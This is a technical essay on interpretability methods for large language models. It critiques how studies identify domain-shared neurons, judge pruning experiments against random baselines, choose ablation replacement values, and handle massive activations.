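Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation*, Jiang, Song and colleagues use it to choose which MLP neurons to train when a model has to translate texts from several fields, such as law, medicine and film subtitles. They look for neurons that are relevant to all the fields and call these neurons consensus-aligned.

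Their input is an importance score, the absolute value of a neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the translation loss with respect to that activation, averaged over examples. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were set to zero. It is closely related to attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping in a value from another input. Unlike a RACE score, the importance score depends on the reference translation and requires a backward pass through the model. On Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues report that scoring with activation times gradient adds an overhead of 144 times ordinary inference, compared with 0.63 times for RACE's projections.

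Jiang and colleagues sort the importance values into bins and compute the mutual information between the bin $b$ and the domain $d$:

$$I(B;D) = \sum_b \sum_d p(b,d)\,\log_2\frac{p(b,d)}{p(b)\,p(d)}$$

The mutual information is zero whenever the bins have the same distribution in every domain. A neuron with high importance on 80 per cent of legal texts and 80 per cent of medical texts has a value of 0 bits. If its importance is high on 90 per cent of legal texts and 10 per cent of medical texts, and the two fields are equally common, the value is 0.53 bits. Jiang and colleagues select the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest values, so they would select a neuron that is equally important in every domain only if fewer than 1 per cent of neurons had values above zero. The formula favours the units that best tell the domains apart, much like the ranking in the printed z-score rule.

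The selection rule requires the *minimum* mutual information over all domains to exceed a threshold, but the formula has already summed over the domains and gives only one number per neuron. Perhaps the rule is meant to use a separate value for each domain, measured between the importance bin and whether the text belongs to that domain. This would still not measure consensus. With four equally common domains, a neuron whose importance bin is constant within each domain but different between domains would reach the maximum of 0.81 bits for every domain, while a neuron that stays in the same bin throughout would get zero.

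Fine-tuning the selected neurons nevertheless worked well. On German-to-English translation with Llama-3.1-8B, it gave an average BLEU score (a measure of word overlap with a reference translation) of 45.0, compared with 39.3 for the model without fine-tuning, 38.6 for training the same number of random neurons, and 43.6 for full fine-tuning. On computing texts, neurons ranked by both importance and mutual information gave 54.8, while those ranked by importance alone gave 46.2, below the 48.1 of the model without fine-tuning.

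A plausible explanation is that the method finds neurons that matter for translation and whose role varies with the subject, so adjusting them is a convenient way to change the model's behaviour in each field. Results on new fields support a general mechanism less consistently. On the Koran, which was absent from training, the selected neurons scored 20.9 and random ones 20.6, but on Chinese microblogs they scored 22.1 and 15.0. The prompts may also have affected which neurons were selected, because each prompt names the field of the text, and a neuron's importance could vary with that word alone.

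One could reverse the criterion and look for neurons that have low mutual information with the domain but high importance in every domain, which would match the stated aim. The importance requirement is essential because a dead neuron also has zero mutual information with the domain.

### How often and how evenly a unit fires

Firing rates ignore the size of an activation and record only whether it is above zero. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used them to find MLP neurons that respond to particular languages. For each neuron they counted the share $p_d$ of tokens in language $d$ on which the output of its non-linear function was positive, rescaled the shares so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

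$$H = -\sum_d q_d \log_2 q_d, \qquad q_d = \frac{p_d}{\sum_{d'} p_{d'}}$$

With two domains, a neuron that fires on 60 per cent of tokens in both has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. If it fires on 60 per cent in one and 6 per cent in the other, the entropy is 0.44 bits. Tang and colleagues took the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific, and required a high firing rate in at least one language (above 0.515 for the largest LLaMA-2 model). To find shared neurons, one would instead select those with high entropy and a high firing rate in every domain. High entropy alone is not enough, because a neuron that fires on only 2 per cent of tokens in each domain also has an entropy of 1 bit.

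Tang and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons mattered by switching them off. GPT-4 graded the largest LLaMA-2 model's answers in Chinese at 4.30 out of 10 normally, 4.18 with random neurons off, and 2.46 with the Chinese-specific neurons off. Switching off one language's neurons had little effect on perplexity in most other languages. When they computed the entropy from mean activations instead of firing rates, the languages separated less cleanly, and removing Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. The z-score method also starts from mean activations, which is a reason to check its results against a frequency-based selection.

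Firing frequency ignores the strength of an activation, so a neuron counts as firing whether its activation is 0.01 or 100. The threshold at zero makes sense for MLP neurons, whose non-linear function suppresses negative inputs, but a residual dimension has no comparable off state, so the same count would only record its sign. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low. With seven languages, a neuron that fires equally often for two and never for the others has an entropy of 1 bit, far below the maximum of 2.81. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons identified by Tang and colleagues were the same.

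*Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) looks for shared neurons directly, by giving a model the same question in ten languages and recording which MLP neurons are active at the last token. For each question, a neuron is all-shared if it is active in all ten versions, partial-shared if it is active in several but not all, specific if it is active in only one, and non-activated if it is active in none. The translations keep the content fixed, a control that is missing when two unrelated datasets are compared. An arithmetic problem can't be translated into a logic puzzle in this way, although researchers could write pairs with the same number and order of steps.

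Almost no neuron in BLOOMZ-7B kept the same type across all the questions in a test set. A label such as "shared" may therefore describe how a neuron behaves on one question better than how it behaves in general. Averaging over a whole dataset, as Tang and colleagues and the z-score method do, hides this variation.

The number of domains also affects the result. If a neuron fires independently with probability 0.9 in each language, it is all-shared for 81 per cent of questions with two languages and 35 per cent with ten. Wang, Haddow and colleagues saw a related effect, with the proportion of partial-shared neurons rising as they increased the number of languages from three to nine. A count of units shared between maths and logic is therefore not comparable with a count of units shared among five kinds of reasoning.

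Later work keeps these categories but changes their boundaries. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies the four types to LLaMA and Qwen models and finds more all-shared neurons in the middle layers, but also more dead ones. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues report many neurons shared by several but not all languages, and add a third class for them between specific and general. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) classifies neurons by importance instead of firing, and counts a neuron as shared only if it is important in every language. Using importance addresses a weakness that *CRANE* (2026) also stresses: a neuron can correlate with a language without being necessary for that language.

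*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distribution of a neuron's activation values between languages, because a single rate or mean loses information. It measures similarity by the overlap coefficient, usually the area shared by two distributions, and groups languages whose distributions are similar. For normally distributed activations with a standard deviation of 0.5, the coefficient is 0.84 when the means are 2.0 and 1.8, and 0.13 when they are 2.0 and 0.5. Like the maximum mean discrepancy, this measure would give an idle neuron a perfect score.

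The definition of sharing can change which domains seem close. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) selects neurons by entropy and finds strong overlap between Indonesian and Malaysian and some among French, Italian and Portuguese. *Sharing Matters*, by Wang, Haddow and colleagues, finds that German shares about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers. These findings need not conflict, because the entropy rule discards neurons that fire evenly for all languages, so overlap among the rest can follow vocabulary and script. *Sharing Matters* instead counts any neuron that is active for some of the translations.

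Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, use neuron overlap to measure how close two languages are. They then use this measure to pick a bridge language that helps a model with a language it knows poorly, and report average gains of about 6 per cent on word translation and 5 per cent on reading comprehension over prompts without a bridge. For LLaMA, however, English was the best bridge by this measure in 9 of 15 language pairs, so always choosing English would be a useful baseline for judging how much the neuron measure adds.

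Language is also a confound in searches for other kinds of neurons, just as format is in searches for reasoning neurons. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, apply the entropy rule to texts from six cultures, then exclude from the results any neurons that the same rule finds for the associated language. On average, 56.7 per cent of the culture neurons remain. A similar step could filter a set of units shared by maths and logic, removing those that respond to short word problems in general.

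### Four units under each statistic

A toy example has four MLP neurons and two domains, maths and logic, with 100 problems each. For simplicity, each neuron has one value per problem, which serves as its projection for RACE, its importance for mutual information and its activation for the firing rate. Neuron A is high on every problem, B is high only in maths, and C is equally weak in both domains. D is 12 on half of the problems in each domain and 0 on the rest. For mutual information, values above 4 go in the high bin.

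| Neuron | Value in maths | Value in logic | RACE score (maths, logic) | Mutual information with domain | Firing rate (maths, logic) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always high | 8 | 8 | 7.8, 7.8 | 0 bits | 1, 1 | 1 bit |
| B: high in one domain | 10 | 0 | 9.7, 0 | 1 bit | 1, 0 | 0 bits |
| C: equal but weak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 bits | 1, 1 | 1 bit |
| D: variable within both | 12 or 0 | 12 or 0 | 5.0, 5.0 | 0 bits | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit |

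The top two neurons by RACE score are B and A for maths, and A and D for logic, so only A is on both lists. Here "shared" means that a neuron's score is large in each domain compared with the rest of the layer.

Selecting the highest mutual information gives B, the only neuron whose behaviour differs between the domains, so "consensus-aligned" in this sense means close to the opposite of "shared". Selecting low mutual information instead cannot separate A, C and D without a further condition on their importance.

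B also has the lowest entropy, so a search for domain-specific neurons would correctly select it. A search for shared neurons would select those with high entropy and, say, a firing rate above 0.6 in both domains, which are A and C. "Shared" here means that a neuron is active equally often in both domains, regardless of how much it contributes.

None of these rules selects D, although it may be the most interesting of the four. Suppose D fires exactly when a maths or logic problem requires considering two cases separately. Its variation would then be evidence that it has the same function in both domains, but under both RACE's penalty and the firing threshold, that variation makes D less likely to be selected. Pairing each maths problem with a random logic problem would not help much, because D would be all-shared for only a quarter of the pairs, specific for half and non-activated for the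 rest.

Pairing problems by whether they require two cases would reveal the pattern, because D would be active in both members of a pair or in neither. The pattern would also show in the mutual information between a neuron's value and the need for two cases, computed separately for each domain. This would be 1 bit for D in both maths and logic, and 0 for A, B and C. The calculation requires labels for the kind of reasoning in each problem, whereas the methods above use only labels for the domain or the correct output.

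## Pruning selected neurons against a random baseline

Yan and colleagues pruned their domain-invariant neurons (DINs) from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to test whether the model uses them. Perplexity rose far more than it did on average when random dimensions were pruned. But their p-value suggests that a few of the random sets did as much damage as the DINs, which could happen if a single influential dimension caused most of the harm.

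### The experiment

Yan and colleagues pruned each of the last six layers separately, numbering them from −6 to −1. In each layer, they compared the perplexity increase from pruning the domain-invariant neurons with the increase from pruning the same number of randomly chosen residual dimensions, across 300 trials. They tested significance with an empirical p-value and a normal approximation.

On source-domain text, pruning the DINs raised perplexity by 5.2 to 8.1 per cent in layers −6 to −2. At layer −6 the rise was 7.99 per cent, compared with an average of 0.07 per cent for the random sets, and the empirical p-value was 0.0332. Yan and colleagues state that the difference is significant in both domains and across all six layers, but in the text they give percentages only for the source domain and layers −6 to −2. They also do not say which two datasets they used, what share of dimensions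 they pruned in this test, or what value they substituted for the pruned ones.

A 7.99 per cent rise in perplexity means that the model's probability for the correct next token fell by 7.4 per cent, as a geometric mean over tokens. The loss could be small at every token or large at a few. If it all came from one token in ten, the probability of those tokens would have dropped to about 46 per cent of its former value. This would be informative if those tokens were the numbers and operators in worked solutions, and much less so if they were names and articles. Measuring perplexity separately for each type of token would show where the loss occurred.

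The pruning test also measures perplexity rather than reasoning accuracy, so the model never has to solve a problem. A model can predict the wording of a solution less well and still reach the right answer, or get one decisive digit wrong with hardly any change in perplexity. A separate comparison of DINs with random neurons does measure accuracy, but it uses the neurons only to choose examples for the prompt and doesn't prune any of them.

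Yan and colleagues conclude that DINs are functionally important for cross-domain generalisation. But their evidence comes from one model, and they give no accuracy figures from the pruning test. Their limitations section describes the result better when it says that the causal role "remains preliminary".

### What the p-value implies

An empirical p-value comes from counting. If $r$ of $n$ random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, the usual formula is

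$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1},$$

where the added ones count the selected set itself. With 300 random sets, nine gives 10/301, or 0.0332, exactly the published figure. Eight would give 0.0299 and ten would give 0.0365. So about nine random sets probably raised perplexity by 7.99 per cent or more, although the average random set raised it by only 0.07 per cent. Yan and colleagues do not report this count. It is an inference from their p-value and the number of trials, as is the rest of the argument here about what caused the damage.

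It is much more likely that most random sets did almost nothing and a few did a lot of harm than that the results were spread widely and symmetrically. A symmetric spread could also put nine sets above 7.99 per cent, but if the damage followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.07 per cent, its standard deviation would have to be about 4.3 percentage points. Strangely, nearly half of the random sets would then improve the model's predictions, and about one in thirty would lower perplexity by 7.8 per cent or more.

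A single dimension could produce this pattern. Yan and colleagues say they used their best settings, including a selection ratio of 0.03, in later experiments unless otherwise noted. If they used that ratio here, they pruned 122 of the 4,096 dimensions in each layer. A random set of 122 has about a 3 per cent chance of including a particular dimension, so about nine of 300 random sets would include it. If pruning that dimension raised perplexity by roughly 8 per cent whatever else was in the set, pruning random sets would do little harm on average, but about nine of the sets would be very harmful. The DINs would look important if they included that dimension, and a selection rule that standardises across the layer would include it if its values were very large.

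The reported average, however, is evidence against this reading. Nine sets with increases of at least 7.99 per cent would by themselves add 0.24 percentage points to the average over 300 sets. Since the reported average is 0.07 per cent, the other 291 sets would have to average about −0.17 per cent, meaning that pruning them slightly improved the model's predictions. This is possible, because instruction tuning does not train a model to minimise perplexity on these datasets, and a small disturbance might happen to help. The 0.07 might also be a median or some other kind of average. Still, the mismatch casts doubt on the count of nine itself, whatever caused the damage.

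The close match between the two nines may also be partly a coincidence. If one dimension did all the damage, the DINs would do about as much harm as a typical random set containing it. About half of those sets would then do more harm than the DINs, so the expected count would be four or five. Nine would be somewhat high but still plausible. The expected count also depends on the selection ratio. At the highest ratio Yan and colleagues tried, 0.1, about 30 random sets would include a given dimension, and a single-dimension explanation would fit much less well.

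The direct check is to repeat the test with the largest dimensions excluded from both the DINs and the pool for the random sets. If pruning the DINs still raises perplexity by about 8 per cent, those dimensions do not cause the damage. If the increase falls close to zero, a few large dimensions caused the original result. A quicker check is to see whether the nine most harmful random sets in the existing runs all contain the same dimension. If they do, that dimension is almost certainly responsible, because the probability that nine random sets of 122 share any dimension is less than one in ten billion.

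A normal approximation would greatly overstate the significance of the result. If nine random sets were at 7.99 per cent and the rest at −0.17 per cent, the standard deviation would be about 1.4 percentage points. The DINs would then lie 5.7 standard deviations above the random mean, which gives a p-value below one in a hundred million on a normal curve. The empirical p-value of 0.0332 is far more reliable.

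The test at layer −6 is also one of twelve, covering six layers and two domains. Dividing the significance threshold of 0.05 by twelve to correct for this lowers it to about 0.004, and the p-value at layer −6 is well above that. Other layers might pass, since the smallest possible p-value with 300 trials is 1/301, or 0.0033, but their values are not in the text. Similar results in neighbouring layers are not independent confirmation, because the residual stream carries the same dimensions from layer to layer. A dimension that matters at layer −6 will probably matter at layer −5 too.

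### What to put in a unit's place

The result of a pruning test depends on the value that replaces the unit's own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. The first, deletion, is the loss of any information the original value carried about the input. The second, spoofing, is harm from the new value, which may lead later layers to treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needs the unit.

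Zero ablation is especially prone to spoofing. If a unit averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, zero is four standard deviations below the mean, and later layers may never have received such a value. Mean ablation replaces the unit's value with its average, and resample ablation replaces it with the unit's value on another random input. Both remove information about the current input as completely as zero ablation does, so the three methods differ only in how much spoofing they add.

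Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement value from an altered version of the same prompt. In Li and Janson's test case, Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model has to supply the name "John". The altered prompt changes only the names, so the replacement value is realistic and most of what it conveys about the original prompt is still correct. For the same reason, the ablation does not delete all the information, and Li and Janson classify it as partial.

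Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the value with the constant that does the least harm on average, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean. No other method that ignores the current input can do less harm. A method that picks replacement values at random does the average harm of the constants it picks, which can't be less than the harm of the best constant. So if another method that ignores the input does more harm, the excess is due to spoofing.

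Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and feed-forward block of GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller language model. For the median component, the middle column gives the harm from the best constant as a share of the harm from each method. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Replacement value | Harm from the best constant, relative to this method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
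|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value on a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value on an altered prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, using the best constant instead of zero avoided almost 89 per cent of the harm while removing just as much information. Zeroing also gave the least similar ranking of components. The percentages may not carry over to single residual dimensions in Llama, but the mechanism applies to any unit whose usual value is far from zero. For example, a residual dimension that is always 12 carries no information about the input. Replacing it with its mean would change nothing, but replacing it with zero could be very damaging if later layers depend on the constant. If Yan and colleagues set the DINs to zero, such a dimension could account for the whole effect, in which case mean ablation would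 make it disappear.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the size of the intervention explicit. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the attribute they assert. The model has to judge whether a statement is true. If $a$ is a neuron's value on one statement, $a'$ its value on the other, and $v$ the replacement value, the "dose" is

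$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a'-a.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing it on the true statement is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and goes past the value for "false". Zeroing it on the false statement is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal for "false". Zeroing therefore doesn't remove the signal in either case.

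Mean ablation is better on average, but it can give very large doses to pairs with little contrast. For example, if the two values are 2.1 and 1.9 and the dataset mean is 2.5, replacing 2.1 with the mean gives a dose of 5.

Comparing domains has a similar problem. If a unit averages 2.0 on maths and 0.5 on logic, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each, zeroing it moves it by four standard deviations in maths and by one in logic. Greater damage in maths, or equal damage in both, would therefore not show how much the unit matters in one domain relative to the other.

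Counterfactual ablation would be the most informative choice for studying shared reasoning, because researchers can change a single step. In the cookie problem from GSM8K, replacing "four batches" with "two batches" changes the total from 96 to 48 and the answer from 6 to 3. In the PrOntoQA item about Fae the cat, replacing "no carnivore is herbivorous" with "every carnivore is herbivorous" reverses the answer. Researchers could run the original problem with a unit set to its value from the altered problem, and check whether the model's answer moves towards the altered problem's answer. Li and Janson warn that the method relies on prompts that match almost token by token, and that suitable pairs are hard to construct for some tasks. Small edits to numbers and quantifiers produce more closely matched prompts than pairing a maths problem with an unrelated logic puzzle.

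### Controls for size and for the kind of text

Yan and colleagues' random sets match the DINs in number but not in activation size. If the DINs have larger activations than average, pruning them changes the hidden state more, which would cause some extra damage even if these neurons had nothing to do with reasoning.

Part of that damage would come from normalisation. Llama divides the hidden state by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared value) before each block reads it. In the earlier example, the layer has 999 ordinary dimensions, spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one dimension at 12, so the root mean square is about 0.48. Zeroing the large dimension lowers it to 0.30, and the other 999 reach the next block 61 per cent larger than before. Zeroing 30 ordinary dimensions instead would make the remaining ones less than 1 per cent larger, so the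 two interventions are hardly comparable.

A fairer baseline would pair each DIN with a random dimension of similar average size and similar variation between inputs. If pruning the DINs still did more damage, size alone could not be the reason. The dimension at 12 would have no partner, because nothing else in its layer is close to it, so it would be reasonable to leave it out of both sets and report the effect of pruning it alone. Increasing the number of trials from 300 to 3,000 would estimate the existing baseline more precisely but would not correct the mismatch in size and variation.

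Studies often compare pruning selected neurons with pruning an unmatched random selection. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, do this for MLP neurons in Llama 3 that they associate with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Two other parts of their design are better suited to showing that neurons are specific to a word class. They first use a chi-squared test to discard neurons that contribute equally often to all four classes, since these are unlikely to encode any one of them. They then measure how often the predicted next word changes word class, which is closer to the neurons' supposed function than perplexity is.

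A search for invariant units cannot discard units that are active in every domain, because those are the units it is meant to find. It needs a control text instead, such as recipes. If pruning the DINs raises perplexity by 8 per cent on maths problems, logic puzzles and recipes alike, the units serve language modelling in general. A rise of 8 per cent on maths and logic but only 1 per cent on recipes would be much better evidence for shared reasoning. The risk of selecting general-purpose units is real, since Wang and colleagues' top-ranked neurons for code mattered even more for Wikipedia text. The control text should share the format of the problems, as a reference text for z-scores should.

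Another option is to measure transfer directly. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) train small bilingual models and test how a preceding translation in the first language affects grammatical judgements in English. They ablate selected units and measure both the model's accuracy and the translation's influence, which they attribute to attention units in the deep layers, not to MLP neurons. A similar test for maths and logic could measure how much a solved maths problem in the prompt helps a model answer a logic question, with and without the DINs. If the DINs carry knowledge from one domain to the other, pruning them should reduce this benefit by more than any general loss of accuracy would explain.

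### When later layers make up for the loss

Pruning can also understate a unit's importance, because other parts of the model may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model from DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that it could complete from factual knowledge, and replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, after they replaced layer 18's output, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more to the predicted word. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the most likely word's score, also lowered it less.

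Together these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score for the predicted word in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Removing a layer could therefore lower the score by much less than the layer normally contributed. Earlier researchers had suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain the compensation there.

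Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation in several model families when they removed individual attention heads and tested on general text. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They attribute part of it to the final normalisation, since removing a head can change the length of the hidden-state vector and so change how the remaining contributions are rescaled. Another part comes from small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head and stop when it is removed.

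Ahmad and colleagues argue that "self-repair" comes from opposition already present in the intact model, which weakens in proportion to the signal, rather than from a reaction to damage. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single MLP neuron in layer 18 accounts for 52.7 per cent of the model's total effect on the true-or-false judgement. They varied this neuron's strength step by step and measured how much later units contributed. The contributions followed roughly straight lines, whereas a backup that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat for a while and then risen. Across four models, 68 of 81 later units had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons.

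Suppose that a unit adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, and that later units subtract a quarter of whatever it adds. Pruning the unit lowers the score by only 3 points, because the later units no longer subtract their 1 point, and this happens without any part of the model detecting the loss. The evidence for this account covers only one task, which the model answers with a single word, so the model may behave differently in longer reasoning.

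Backup components can be hard to find by pruning one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this problem in GPT-2 small, where researchers had already documented eight backup heads for the task of supplying the right name. It first ranks heads by the damage from removing each one alone. In that ranking, a randomly chosen backup head comes above a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. The figure rises to 94 per cent when heads are ranked by how much their importance grows after the three main heads are removed. So the tiny average damage from pruning random dimensions in the DIN test does not show that the model has no use for them.

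The amount of compensation also depends on how much one removes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads one after another from Pythia-410M, a small open model. The backup response grows as more heads are removed, while the heads that suppress copying lose nearly all of their effect by the tenth removal. Pruning 122 dimensions together may therefore cause very different damage from the sum of pruning each one alone, and damage from pruning the whole set does not show that every unit in it is important.

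Later layers probably compensate little for pruning in the layers that Yan and colleagues tested. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so layer −6 is the 27th and only five layers after it can compensate. McGrath and colleagues found that very late layers affect the output almost entirely directly, because few layers follow them. The increases of 5.2 to 8.1 per cent should therefore be close to the full effect of the intervention, whether that effect comes from lost information or from an unsuitable replacement value.

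However, pruning this late limits what the test can detect. Perplexity is measured on a fixed text, so a change at layer −6 doesn't affect what the first 27 layers compute at any token. Any reasoning step the model completes in those layers stays intact, and pruning only affects what the last five layers can read from it. The test is therefore better at detecting dimensions that help turn a finished result into a prediction than dimensions that help produce the result. Finding the latter would require pruning in the middle layers, where compensation is strongest, and measuring how later units change as well as how much the output degrades.

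## Units that are large on every input

Many language models have a few residual dimensions that take very large values on almost any text, and deleting those values can ruin a model for every task. These dimensions are the main rival explanation of why "consistent" units matter. Such a dimension would look consistent across maths and logic, and pruning it would raise perplexity on both, even if it played no part in reasoning.

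### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a hidden-state value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta model, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. On short inputs, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state were massive. They occurred in two fixed dimensions, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occurred only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occurred at words such as "and" and "of".

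"Outlier dimension" is a broader term for any residual dimension whose values are far larger than the rest on nearly every input. Dettmers and co-workers had already described dimensions that exceed 6 in magnitude at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained a massive activation. A check for outliers therefore has to cover both dimensions that spike at one or two tokens and dimensions that are moderately large throughout a text.

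The spikes hardly depend on the input. Across 100 long texts, the largest spike in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5 per cent of the mean. When every input begins with the same begin-of-text marker, the spike at that marker is identical whether the text is a maths problem, a logic puzzle or a recipe, because attention at each position uses only the current token and earlier ones.

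Models without a dedicated start token come close to this. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, Qwen3-4B, and found that once the spike has formed, the first token's hidden state keeps nearly the same length and direction whatever the input.

### How a spike forms

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the spikes through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the huge values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Qwen3-8B has 72 blocks, with attention and feed-forward blocks counted separately. Its spikes appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72. In Llama 3 8B, counted the same way, the cancellation happens only at the last of 64 blocks.

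Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found what triggers the spike in six models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama. In Llama-3.2-1B, the feed-forward block of the second layer produces the spike. When they gave this model five random tokens, the block's output still contained the usual spike. At the first token, one of the 2,048 numbers entering the block was 8.8, while all the others were below 2 in magnitude.

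The block turns a moderately large input into an enormous output because it multiplies two readings of the same vector. Suppose one input number $x$ is large enough to dominate, and neuron $j$ reads it with weights $g_j$ and $u_j$. The neuron's value is then approximately

$$v_j \approx g_j\,u_j\,x^2 \qquad \text{if } g_j x > 0,$$

and close to zero otherwise. Doubling $x$ quadruples the output. In Llama-3.2-1B, a single one of the 8,192 MLP neurons in this block dominates the result, and its output vector is concentrated in a few residual dimensions, which is where the spikes appear.

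Normalisation then makes the first token's vector nearly constant. LLaMA2-7B's two largest spikes average 2,557 and −1,507. If a hidden state with 4,096 entries contains these two values and the other entries are around 0.5 in magnitude, its root mean square is about 46. After normalisation, the spikes are about 55 and −32, and the other entries are about 0.01. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the other entries encode. Without the spikes, those entries would be more than 90 times larger after normalisation.

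This constant vector attracts attention. In the layer after the spike forms in Llama-3.2-1B, the first token receives 89 per cent of the attention on average, a pattern called an attention sink. Mao and colleagues overwrote the triggering number at the first token. When they set it to −7.5 or lower, the share fell to about 46 per cent and the massive activations disappeared, so the sink depends on this channel. But the share stayed near 89 per cent for all values down to −2.5, including zero, so removing the high value is not enough to weaken the sink.

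It is less clear why training produces spikes. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) find that the growth of spikes during pretraining correlates closely with how well a model withstands small disturbances of its input vectors. This is consistent with spikes helping to stabilise the model on any text, but a correlation does not show that they do.

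### What happens without them

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that zeroing the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B made perplexity infinite. Setting them to their average values, or zeroing four values of median size instead, had almost no effect. They concluded that massive activations work like fixed bias terms, constants that later layers have learned to rely on.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models. They changed each spike once, at the layer where it first appears. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the models.

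| Model | Unchanged | Spikes set to zero | Spikes set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B have massive activations but barely depend on them. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail without them, though sharp early growth in the activations followed by a long plateau was a weak sign. A large activation therefore doesn't prove that the model depends on that unit, and each model needs its own test.

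The same is true of weights. Yu and co-workers had traced the spikes to individual weights in the matrix that produces a feed-forward block's output, and called them super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in each. But when they zeroed the largest weights in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, there was no measurable effect. This shows that weight size is a poor way to find critical weights, though those five models may still have some.

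Their results also show that perplexity can worsen far more than accuracy. In OLMo-7B, an open research model, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a four-option science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. The test scores the options by their perplexity and doesn't require the model to write anything, so a badly damaged model can still rank the right option first.

Larger models are fragile too. According to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, disrupting a tiny set of neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model can raise perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Performance degrades in sudden jumps rather than gradually.

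### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that are highly active on every task, which is much like searching for domain-invariant neurons. They define a neuron as a row or column of any main weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward blocks, which gives 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Each neuron belongs to one block, so removing it deletes much less than removing a residual dimension does.

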